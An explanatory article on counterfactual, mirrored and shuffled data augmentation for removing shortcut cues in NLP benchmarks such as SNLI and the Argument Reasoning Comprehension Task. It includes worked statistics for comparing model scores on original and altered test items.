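# Counterfactual and Shuffled Data Augmentation Against Benchmark Shortcuts

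## Shortcuts in benchmarks and the idea of adding altered examples

Counterfactual and shuffled data augmentation change a dataset so that a machine-learning model cannot do well on it by following accidental patterns. Researchers edit or reorder existing examples and add the results to the training or test data. They hope that the accidental pattern will then stop predicting the answer, so the model has to rely on something better.

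The models discussed here learn from examples, each an input with its correct answer, or label. Researchers usually split a collection of examples at random. They train the model on the larger part, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set, which is new to the model. A benchmark is a test set, often with a training set attached, that many groups share so that they can compare results.

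With a random split, any regularities that the training set contains by accident also appear in the test set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. A network could solve this task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score equally well on the ordinary test set, so the score doesn't reveal which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network dropped to random guessing because it had learned to rely on position.

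An outside test, or out-of-distribution test, uses items from another source for the same task and can expose this kind of failure in real applications. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

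### What a hypothesis gives away

Most studies of altered examples work with natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The standard dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built from photo captions and described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed about 2,500 online workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions, one certainly true of the photo, one possibly true and one certainly false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The corpus has 570,152 pairs, including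 10,000 in the test set. Since workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, a blind guess is right about a third of the time.

The hypothesis that a pet is sitting on a couch is true of some photos and false of others, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal the correct label. Yet Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 69% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67% with an off-the-shelf program that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. Models that receive only part of the input are called blind models, and researchers also use them to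 audit altered data.

Word choice explains much of the 69% accuracy. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 84% of those of "no" and 88% of those of "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues add "never" and "nothing", and attribute the pattern to workers wanting to write quickly. Negating something is a fast way to make a false caption, and a sleeping person contradicts almost any activity. The instructions to workers probably also explain why "outdoors" marks entailment and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" mark neutral items. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, though, so that accuracy has to come from many small cues, including sentence length. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words or punctuation marks are neutral, and half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

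The problem is how the items are distributed, not whether their labels are correct. When Bowman and colleagues had other workers check about a tenth of the pairs, the consensus matched the original writer's label 91% of the time.

A blind model's success proves that the cues are there, but not that a model reading both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test into "easy" items, which their blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, and then ran three strong systems of the day on both. The best scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap is large, but 72.7% is still far above the third expected from guessing, so the system had learned a good deal besides the cues, and the easy items may also be easier for legitimate reasons. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) measured reliance on the cues more cleanly by pairing the hypotheses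 with premises that carried no information, so that a model had only the hypothesis to go on. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was still 23.3 points more accurate on the easy hypotheses than on the hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing.

Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses then predicted 86% to 96% of the labels correctly. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Newer datasets may have fewer shortcuts. On the dataset in *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures, models without the premise get F1 scores of only 21% to 29%. Comparing these scores with a chance level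 of one third makes the dataset look somewhat better than it should, because always giving the same answer earns an F1 score of about 17% when three labels are equally common.

### Shortcuts and core features

A shortcut, or cue, is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset but doesn't make it right. A core feature makes the answer right and keeps predicting it in other datasets. In the toy example, shape is the core feature and position is the shortcut.

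Correlations alone cannot separate these two kinds of feature, because both predict the label within the dataset. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) therefore uses a distinction from causal inference. An association is spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause of the feature and the label, and no causal path runs between them. In practice, one imagines changing only the feature and asks whether the correct label would change. For example, removing the beach from a picture of a seagull would not change the correct label.

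Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the running example of a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The watery background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by appearance, but a core feature if the task is to classify them by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being found near water, from those that arise in sampling, as when only the waterbird photos happen to carry a photographer's signature. The negation cue in SNLI is mostly a sampling correlation, since it comes from how the workers wrote.

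The word "not" is a less clear-cut case than the beach, because deleting it from "The dogs are not running" usually does change the right answer. The spurious step is inferring "contradiction" from the presence of "not" without regard to the premise. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) generalises this to the principle that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label by itself, because meaning lies in how words combine. This standard is stricter than the causal one. It treats even "amazing" in a film review as a spurious cue, although calling a film amazing is surely part of what makes a review favourable.

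### Bringing one word back to chance

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and 100 of its hypotheses contain "not". Of these, 80 are contradictions, 10 are entailments and 10 are neutral. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not" is right for 80% of these hypotheses.

Is that more than luck? Gardner and colleagues use a standard test. If p is the observed share of one label, p₀ the share expected by chance and n the number of occurrences, then

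z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

With p = 0.8, p₀ = 1/3 and n = 100, z is about 9.9. They ran this test on about 28,000 different words in SNLI, and with their correction for testing so many, the threshold is roughly 5. The z for the invented "not" example is well above that. If the word had occurred only five times, with four contradictions, the share would still be 80%, but z would be 2.2, which is too low to be confident that there was a cue at all.

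To bring the word to chance, one adds items that contain "not" and have the other two labels.

| Items containing "not" | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Added | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0% |
| Together | 80 | 80 | 80 | 33% |

Added examples can be made by editing existing ones, called seed examples. In one seed example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" contradicts the hypothesis "The dogs are not moving". If the premise is changed to "Two dogs are lying still in a field", it entails the hypothesis. If it is changed to "Two dogs are in a field", it neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Both are counterfactual, or label-flipping, edits, which are small changes to a seed example that change its correct answer. A label-preserving edit moves the cue but keeps the correct answer. If the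 right option in a multiple-choice test comes first too often, shuffling the options is enough. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between altered test items in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*.

Adding altered examples unevenly can create a new cue. If editors wrote one entailment from each of the 80 contradictions and added nothing else, the dataset would hold 80 contradictions, 90 entailments and 10 neutral items with "not". The word would then be a fairly good sign that the answer is not "neutral". Deleting items can also create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral items, so it starts to predict those labels. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

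The 140 added items break only the shortcut based on "not". If "sleeping" marked contradictions before, it still does, and long hypotheses still tend to be labelled neutral. The coverage of altered examples is the share of a dataset's shortcuts that they break, and here it is limited to one word.

Some designs remove more shortcuts. Suppose that editors keep each of the 100 hypotheses unchanged and write two new premises for it, one for each of the other labels. This gives 300 items, 100 per label, in which every hypothesis occurs once with each label, so nothing about the hypothesis alone, such as its wording or length, can predict the label within this set. Kaushik and colleagues collected premise edits like these for SNLI, as well as edits to hypotheses. But the balance holds only for the hypotheses chosen as seeds, and it does not remove cues in the premise, where the editors' own habits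 may add new ones, or cues that depend on both sentences. For example, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others.

### Three views of what altered examples are good for

This arithmetic describes the data. What a model will learn from the data is a separate matter, and here researchers disagree.

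Supporters expect that a model deprived of the shortcut will learn the core feature. If "not" no longer predicts anything, training does not reward relying on it, and the only features that still predict the answer in both the seed and its edited copy are those the editor had to change. Kaushik and colleagues hoped to separate spurious from genuine associations this way, and considered their results encouraging. *CoBA* (2025) still treats it as established that counterfactual data reduce reliance on spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds that "nobody is" occurs in SNLI only in contradictions, and proposes counterfactuals from a language model as the remedy.

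Recent support also comes from medical imaging. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes training sets in which the direction of the X-ray through the chest predicted whether the patient had fluid around the lungs. Adding label-preserving edits, generated images with the direction switched and the diagnosis unchanged, made the classifier depend less on direction without making it worse at the diagnosis. The researchers measured this with images from a second, independent generator, so the improvement was not just familiarity with the first one's style. This is good evidence that the method works on a shortcut that the experimenters chose and could switch at will, but nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in SNLI.

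Critics question whether the edits themselves cause the improvement, since more training data of almost any kind tends to help. A fair test compares the augmented data with the same number of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran this test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* and found no advantage in generalization. On test items with an added negation, the augmented data made performance worse. One plausible reason for the lack of advantage is that an edited copy repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh example would.

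Critics also worry that the model will switch to another cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that models pick up shortcuts partly because training rewards right answers however the model reaches them, and partly because models tend to learn whatever is simplest. If the edits remove "not" as a useful cue, relying on "sleeping" may still be simpler than working out what a premise implies. This could happen even if the edits completely eliminated reliance on the cue they targeted, so lower reliance on that cue cannot settle the argument.

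A third view is that altered examples should be kept for testing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit items from the test sets of ten datasets, usually so that the answer changed. They provided no such items for training, because a model could find new simple patterns in those too, and the altered test would then be open to the same objection as the original. They say that failure on the altered items shows that a model has not grasped the task, but success cannot confirm that it has, because no editor can cover every variation. Huang and colleagues have doubts about training on counterfactuals but also see value in testing with them.

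## How altered examples are generated

An invented item from a test of simple reasoning has the premises "Every boat in the harbour is red" and "The Heron is in the harbour". A model has to answer "true" or "false" to the claim "The Heron is red", and the correct answer is "true". The invented dataset containing this item has two accidental patterns. When a premise contains "every", the answer is usually "true", and the general premise usually comes first in true items and second in false ones.

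Researchers alter such items in four main ways. The answer they assign to the altered item determines whether training rewards the model for reacting to the change or for ignoring it.

| Operation | Altered item | New answer | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Same premises, but the claim is "The Heron is not red" | False | Reacting to the negation |
| Label-flipping edit | "Every boat in the harbour is blue", the rest unchanged | False | Reacting to the edited word |
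| Reordering | "The Heron is in the harbour" now comes first | True | Ignoring the order |
| Scrambling | "Red harbour the in is Heron the" | A wrong option, or the class "nonsense" | Reacting to broken word order |

Mirroring adds a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer reversed. Each set of premises then occurs once with each answer, so the premises alone can't predict the answer, and the "every" cue is gone. But "not" becomes a cue unless true and false claims were equally common to begin with. If the dataset has 100 claims without "not" and 70 of them are true, mirroring adds 100 claims with "not", of which 70 are false, so "not" predicts "false" 70% of the time. Mirroring also leaves cues that depend on the premises and claim together. A model could answer "true" whenever both mention the same colour and the claim has no "not", without checking where the Heron is.

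A label-flipping edit can change any part of the item, and mirroring is a mechanical special case. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the first premise leaves "every", the order of the premises and the whole claim unchanged, so the model has to compare the colours to distinguish the edited item from its seed. It still doesn't have to read the second premise, however many colour swaps are added, because the edits only force it to use the parts they vary.

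Reordering breaks the link between position and answer if each order appears equally often with each answer. It doesn't weaken word cues, because the reordered Heron item is one more true item that contains "every". Reordering is also safe only where order carries no meaning. For example, "The owner painted the Heron red" and "Then she painted it blue" cannot be swapped. The same condition applies to shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question or the documents a model has to consult. Reordering the steps of a solution, which a later section covers, is riskier.

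Scrambling is useful when models pick the option that shares the most words with the premises. A wrong option made by scrambling the right one shares just as many, so counting shared words no longer works. But the right option is then the only grammatical one, which gives the model a new and probably easier cue. If scrambled text keeps its original answer in training, it would teach the model to ignore word order, which most people who use scrambled text want to prevent.

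### A mirrored argument test

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) mirrored a whole benchmark, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that leads from the reason to the claim, and the model has to pick the right one. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google". The wrong one, "All other search engines redirect to Google", would make the same reason support the opposite claim. The wrong warrant does this in every item because the dataset's creators asked for warrants that would.

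BERT, a language model from 2018, chose the right warrant in 77% of the test items in the best of 20 training runs. People without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao found this hard to believe, since the items call for knowledge about monopolies and search engines that the 1,210 training items do not supply. They therefore looked for words that give the right warrant away, and defined three quantities for a cue k in a dataset of n items:

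- applicability, α = the number of items in which k occurs in one warrant and not in the other;
- productivity, π = the share of those α items in which the warrant containing k is the right one;
- coverage, ξ = α / n.

Coverage here describes a single cue, unlike the coverage of altered examples in the previous section. With two warrants to choose from, a cue helps whenever π is above one half.

The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% over the whole dataset. How far would it get a model? One that picks the warrant with "not" where the cue applies, and guesses elsewhere, has an expected accuracy of

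½ + ξ(π − ½) = 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.11 ≈ 57%.

On the test set alone, where productivity is 52% and coverage 77%, the same rule's accuracy is below 52%. So "not" alone is far from enough to explain an accuracy of 77%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in phrases like "will not" and "cannot".

Blind models gave a better idea of the cues' combined effect. With only the two warrants, BERT's best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best run to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and get 77%, which would mean that cues account for all of BERT's performance. This sum is less reliable than it looks, because it relies on the best of 20 runs. In the median run, BERT scored 67.5% with the warrants alone, and the score fell to 57% with the reason added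 and 50% with the claim added.

The mirrored test, which negates each claim and reverses its label, is stronger evidence. Niven and Kao could do this without rejudging each item because the wrong warrant always supports the opposite claim. For example, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. They added these copies to the originals, so a model that chooses by the warrants' wording picks the same warrant for both claims and gets exactly one of the two right. On this combined set, BERT's best run fell to 53% accuracy and its median to 50.5%.

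Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, ran six older systems on the mirrored data. The winner of the original competition fell from 71% to 50%, and the other five scored between 47% and 56%. Rodrigues and colleagues also trace the benchmark's main shortcut, the word "not", to how the warrants were written. The annotators wrote the wrong warrant first, then changed it as little as possible to get the right one, and the easiest way to do that was to add "not".

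Niven and Kao (2019) originally reported in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that BERT stayed at chance even after training on mirrored data. They correct this on the page that holds their code, where they state that the training set contained the original claims, plus copies with the two warrants swapped. Only the validation and test items had negated claims. Training therefore still rewarded attention to "not", a cue that the test removed. BERT then scored 53%, about as well as guessing, so removing the warrant cues from the test did not bring out any reasoning. Niven and Kao maintain that negating the claims eliminated the warrant cues, but they also mention additional cues that involve claims and warrants together. Mirroring can leave such cues in place, as in the Heron item.

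Later models score much higher on the mirrored task. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained several models on the repaired dataset and averaged five runs of each. RoBERTa-Large reached 81.5%, T5-Large 74.3% and GPT-2 only 54.0%, compared with 90.9% for people with training. When they removed parts of the input and trained the models again, the scores stayed close to those with the full input. A model that cannot see the claim can only score 50% on a fully mirrored test, so the part RoBERTa did not need must have been the reason. This is a concern because the task is meant to test whether a reason supports a claim. However, a person who reads "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the two warrants can make a sensible guess without the reason, so accidental patterns need not account for all of the 81.5%.

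Research on argument reasoning now uses much wider collections of tasks. *ArgBench* (2026) covers 46 tasks, on which GPT-4.1 performed best and the largest open-weight models came fairly close. Prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning did poorly on argument reasoning in three model families, often because the models mishandled emotional language or didn't follow the instructions. This kind of ranking doesn't show how much the models' scores depend on pairings of claim and warrant.

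In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba (2019) found that BERT exploited single-word cues in the commonsense benchmark COPA, then extended the dataset to remove them.

### What scrambled text teaches

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on ordinary questions about short passages, then replaced each wrong option in the test with a randomly chosen sentence from the passage, with its words shuffled. On MCScript, where each question has two options, accuracy fell from 88% to 14.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model usually chose the scrambled sentence over the readable right answer, apparently because the scrambled sentence had more words in common with the passage.

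For one question about a sum of money, Si and colleagues added a scrambled wrong option word by word and tracked the probability the model gave the right answer. That probability was 89% when the wrong option was empty and 10% once all twelve words and punctuation marks were in place. Adding the single word "number" lowered it from 79% to 46%.

They also trained BERT on passages with scrambled words and the original answers, then tested it on normal passages. It reached 86.5% on MCScript, almost as high as when it was trained on normal passages, but dropped from 63% to 47% on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. For MCScript, at least, BERT hardly needed word order during training. Many MCScript questions are about everyday routines, and a model can answer many of them without the passage. BERT scored 77% that way.

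In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps to add scrambled text to the training data with its own label. They used film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and questions sorted by type, such as questions about places or people. They first trained models in the normal way, then shuffled the words in the test sentences that each model got right. BERT kept its original answer for 83% of the reviews and 67% of the questions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that had no pre-training on other text, kept it for 92% and 94%.

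These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they may seem, because a model that can only answer "positive" or "negative" cannot reject a scrambled review, and the original label is the natural guess. Taware and colleagues accept this, but consider it more significant that the models remained so confident.

Taware and colleagues then added a class for shuffled sentences, about as large as the average existing class, and retrained the models. BERT recognised 98% of the shuffled reviews and 95% of the shuffled questions, and its accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed. The LSTM recognised only 33% and 28%, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 80% to 68%. They attributed the difference to pre-training, during which BERT had already learned a good deal about how sentences are structured.

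But a model can spot broken sentences and still judge intact ones by keywords. Taware and colleagues give the example of "I am reading the book Happy Days", which a typical sentiment model would call positive because of "happy". The experiment included no intact sentences with misleading keywords, so it did not test whether the extra class fixes this problem. A second experiment suggests that what a model learns from an added class can be narrow. When the extra class contained ordinary Wikipedia sentences instead of shuffled ones, BERT recognised 99% of new Wikipedia sentences in the film-review task but still gave 84% of shuffled reviews their original answer.

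Training on scrambled wrong answers is now best known from models that match images with captions, such as NegCLIP, which has its own section below.

### When reordering adds nothing

Reordering can only teach a model something if the model sees the order. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. The task is to check an answer against its source documents by deciding, for each pair of answer and source sentences, whether the source sentence supports the answer sentence, contradicts it or is irrelevant. The paper compares models that read one pair at a time with a model that reads the answer and all the documents together.

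To enlarge the training set, Chu and colleagues put the documents of each of the 490 training items into eight random orders. For a pair-wise model, this only duplicates the data, because the reordered items break down into the same pairs with the same labels and the model isn't given the document order. When they trained pair-wise models on the enlarged set, validation scores did not improve and training stopped a few rounds earlier.

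The model that reads everything together did improve, with its F1 score rising from 76.4 to 79.6 on the validation data. F1 combines the share of the evidence a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Chu and colleagues credit the reordering with removing a position shortcut. That is plausible, but the enlarged set was also eleven times as large as the original and included 976 items with some of the documents left out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reordering.

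The effect of shuffling also depends on which unit is shuffled. In training, Chu and colleagues shuffled whole documents but kept the sentences within each one in order. When they shuffled individual sentences at test time, the joint model's F1 on contradictions dropped from 89 to 70, the level of a pair-wise model with the same backbone. Sentence order carries meaning, for instance by showing what "it" or "however" refers to, so shuffling sentences removes real evidence along with any position cue.

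Niven and Kao's swapped warrants may also have given BERT nothing new to learn. Their models score each warrant separately and then compare the two scores, so a copy that only swaps the warrants' positions and changes the label to match adds no information. A "nonsense" class is worse than uninformative for a model that ignores word order, such as one that averages a sentence's word vectors. The scrambled sentence and its seed are then the same input with two different labels, so the model cannot learn to tell them apart.

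### From a cue to a training set

Most projects that produce altered examples in bulk find a cue, propose edits, check the labels, remove duplicates, balance the result, and then mix it with the original data.

The search for a cue can start with word counts, using Niven and Kao's measures or the z test from the previous section, and with a blind model, which also picks up cues that nobody thought to count. A cue's productivity and coverage both matter, because a word that points to the correct answer 95% of the time but applies to only one item in a thousand raises a model's expected accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

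The proposals can come from a fixed rule, a person or a language model (machine-written edits have their own section). Rules take little effort to apply but only work where the dataset has a suitable structure, as it did in the argument task. People are slower. Chu and colleagues had people write contradictions because annotators had found only 94 in the source documents, compared with 4,565 supporting pairs. The writers spent four to eight minutes on each contradicting paragraph. They skipped sentences that state a preference or a definition, since reversing a preference just gives a different preference.

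False accepts occur during checking. Suppose an editor changes the Heron's second premise to "The Heron is in the boatyard" and labels the item "false". The label is wrong because the premises no longer give any information about the Heron's colour, which may well be red. But this is an easy mistake to make, and a checker who also makes it will pass the item.

The share of false accepts depends on the proposals as much as on the checker. If a checker passes 95% of correctly labeled edits and 20% of mislabeled ones, and 100 of 1,000 proposed edits are mislabeled, it accepts 855 correctly labeled edits and 20 mislabeled ones, a false-accept share of 2.3%. With 300 mislabeled proposals and the same checker, the share is 8.3%.

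This arithmetic treats the checker's errors as random, and they often aren't. If the checker is itself a model that has learned to associate "every" with "true", it will tend to reject the perfectly good item in which every boat is blue and the answer is "false". It will tend to pass bad items whose wrong label agrees with the cue. A filter like that throws out the examples that would have broken the shortcut and keeps errors that strengthen it. (What false accepts do to the trained model is a question for the mathematical models further on.)

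Automatic similarity checks are meant for label-preserving edits, but they can miss a change that alters the label. They accept a new wording if a program rates it close enough to the old one, and words used in similar contexts, such as "red" and "blue", get similar ratings. The program may therefore accept the blue boats as a paraphrase of the red ones and keep the answer "true". Branco and colleagues, who used a word-replacement program to make test items, cite an earlier study which found that such programs do not always preserve meaning and can introduce up to 38% grammatical errors. That study recommended a threshold of 0.98 for the similarity of whole sentences, while Branco and colleagues used 0.9.

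Scrambled text needs a check too, since a random order may make sense. In one of their tests, Si and colleagues added a scrambled mixture of the question and the wrong options to the end of the passage. They counted the single-word changes needed to turn the original into the scrambled version, divided that count by the length of the text, and reshuffled until the result exceeded a threshold. They also reshuffled if any wrong option remained intact, because the passage might then have supported it.

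Human checks give a rough idea of how often careful writers make mistakes. In Chu and colleagues' project, someone other than the writer agreed with the writer on 95% of the explicit contradictions, such as "decreases" for "increases", and on 91% of those that require inference. The writers revised the rest until they passed. Some disagreements were about whether a contradiction was explicit, so presumably fewer than 5% to 9% of the labels were wrong.

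Duplicates in training data are mostly a nuisance, because they give some seed examples more weight than others. Two identical items with different answers are more serious, and usually mean that one of them is a false accept. Near-copies do the most harm when they are split between the training and test sets. If the model trains on a seed and is tested on its edited version, it may do well only because it has memorized the seed. Chu and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data before anyone wrote a contradiction.

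Balancing then requires counting again on the mixed data, including the new words, because the altered examples may have introduced their own cues, like the "not" in the mirrored Heron claims. Chu and colleagues added each written contradiction as a new document at the end of the sources. This would have made being the last document a strong cue, so they shuffled the documents afterwards. They also had different people write for the training, validation and test sets so that a model could not benefit from learning one writer's style.

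Even so, the written contradictions seem to have differed recognisably from natural ones. The test set contained 24 contradictions that occurred naturally in the sources. Two pair-wise models trained only on general inference data recognised eight and ten of them. After training on Chu and colleagues' data, in which nearly all the contradictions were purpose-written, the same types of model recognised one and none, although they had become much better at recognising written contradictions. The joint model found 18. With only 24 items, the exact numbers mean little, but a fall from ten to none is hard to attribute to chance. Chu and colleagues conclude that the pair-wise models had learned what a constructed contradiction looks like.

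## How to compare scores on the original and the altered test

Chu and colleagues' pair-wise models failed on natural contradictions, which a test made only of purpose-written contradictions would not have revealed. To detect such a failure, a study needs at least two training sets and three tests, which give a grid of six scores.

| Training data | Original test | Altered test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
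| Ordinary | Accuracy while the shortcuts still work | How far that accuracy depends on what the edits changed | How far ordinary training carries over to another source |
| Augmented | Whether the altered examples cost ordinary accuracy | Whether the model can handle edits of this kind | Whether it learned something that holds beyond this dataset and its editors |

The top row shows scores after ordinary training, before any attempt to fix the problem. If a model scores 80% on the original test and 60% on the altered one, it probably relied on something the edits changed, unless the altered items are harder. In the bottom row, a slightly lower score on the original test isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a model that stops using shortcuts should lose some of the points they earned on that test.

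The altered-test score in the bottom row is the easiest to raise and the hardest to interpret. The same people or programs usually make both the altered training examples and the altered test items, so a model can gain by learning patterns in how they edit. Testing on a type of edit that was absent from training is stricter, and retraining a blind model on the mixed data can show whether the edits introduced new cues (later sections cover both). The outside test comes closest to measuring what the augmentation is meant to improve.

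*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to interpret the grid without its last column. Researchers train a model on the original data, score it on both tests, then train it a little further on some altered examples and score it again. If the altered-test score rises to match the original-test score, and the original-test score stays the same, the original data likely lacked variety. If neither score changes, a few more examples of this kind are not enough to fix the weakness. If the original-test score falls, the altered items contradict the original ones in some way, and the model is learning the altered items at the expense of the original ones.

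*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found this last pattern in RoBERTa models that judge claims about tables. Further training on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples raised their scores on counterfactual tests and lowered them on the original ones. The drop could mean that the models had stopped using shortcuts, or that they had learned a new cue from the edits. These scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

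An outside test is only informative with a fair baseline. Suppose a study gets these results:

| Training data | Original test | Altered test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary examples | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| 12,000 ordinary examples | 81% | 61% | 67% |
| 10,000 ordinary and 2,000 altered examples | 80% | 74% | 67% |

Augmentation seems to add 14 points on the altered test and two on the outside test when compared with training on the 10,000 ordinary examples. Compared with training on 12,000 ordinary examples, it adds 13 points on the altered test and nothing on the outside test, where 2,000 more ordinary examples would have helped just as much. The 13-point gain shows only that the model got better at items like those it was trained on. This is why Huang and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. The number of training steps should match too. Scores also vary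 between training runs, as BERT's did on the argument task, so each row needs several runs before anyone can attribute a small difference to the data.

### One model, two versions of each item

Suppose a trained model answers the original and altered versions of 1,000 items. It gets both versions right on 710 items, only the original right on 90, and only the altered version right on 50.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong | Total |
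|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

A model has an accuracy of 80% on the original test and 76% on the altered one. Its consistency, the share of items it gets right in both versions, is 71%. With those accuracies, consistency could have been anywhere from 56% to 76%, so readers cannot calculate it if a study reports only the accuracies.

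Could the drop of four points be luck? The 860 items with the same result in both versions have no bearing on the direction of the change. The other 140 do. If the edits made no difference on average, each of these items would be as likely to change one way as the other, like 140 tosses of a coin. One would then expect about 70 items to be right only in the original, give or take 5.9 (one standard deviation, √140 / 2). The actual 90 is 3.4 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test uses the square of this number. With b for the items right only in the original and c for those right only in the altered version,

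χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 50)² / 140 ≈ 11.4.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases, and a value of 11.4 or more in fewer than one case in a thousand. If only a few items change, the exact coin-toss probabilities are more reliable than this formula.

Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of items:

z = (0.80 − 0.76) / √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 2.2.

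The drop is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 to 6.3 points when the analysis keeps the pairs together.

Pairing helps because an item that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for two models, A and B, that answer the same questions. It works equally well for one model and two versions of each item:

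SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B,

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how far a score might be off by chance, and r is the correlation between the two sets of results. In the worked case r is about 0.6, so the standard error of the drop is 1.2 points instead of 1.9.

Some of the 140 changes may have nothing to do with the edits. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they would change some answers even if they saw the same items twice. Running the original test twice shows how many answers change this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check as a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. For studies that compare more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes,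 2026) extends Miller's formulas and corrects for making many comparisons at once.

### Several variants of one item

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 200 seed examples with five variants each, and all five variants of a seed always give the same result. The study then has only 200 independent results. The model is right on 18 seeds only in the original and on 10 only in the altered version. Counting seeds instead of pairs lowers McNemar's statistic from 11.4 to 2.3, so the drop is no longer significant, although it is still four points.

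A clustered standard error adjusts for how alike the variants of the same seed question are. To calculate it, one subtracts the average score difference from each pair's difference, adds up the results within each seed, squares each sum, and adds the squares. Taking the square root of that total and then dividing by the number of pairs gives the standard error. When Miller applied clustering to ordinary scores, the standard error was three times as large as the naive one on DROP, a set of questions about shared passages, and nearly twice as large on a set of maths problems that repeats each problem in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument* accounts for the similarity between variants by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

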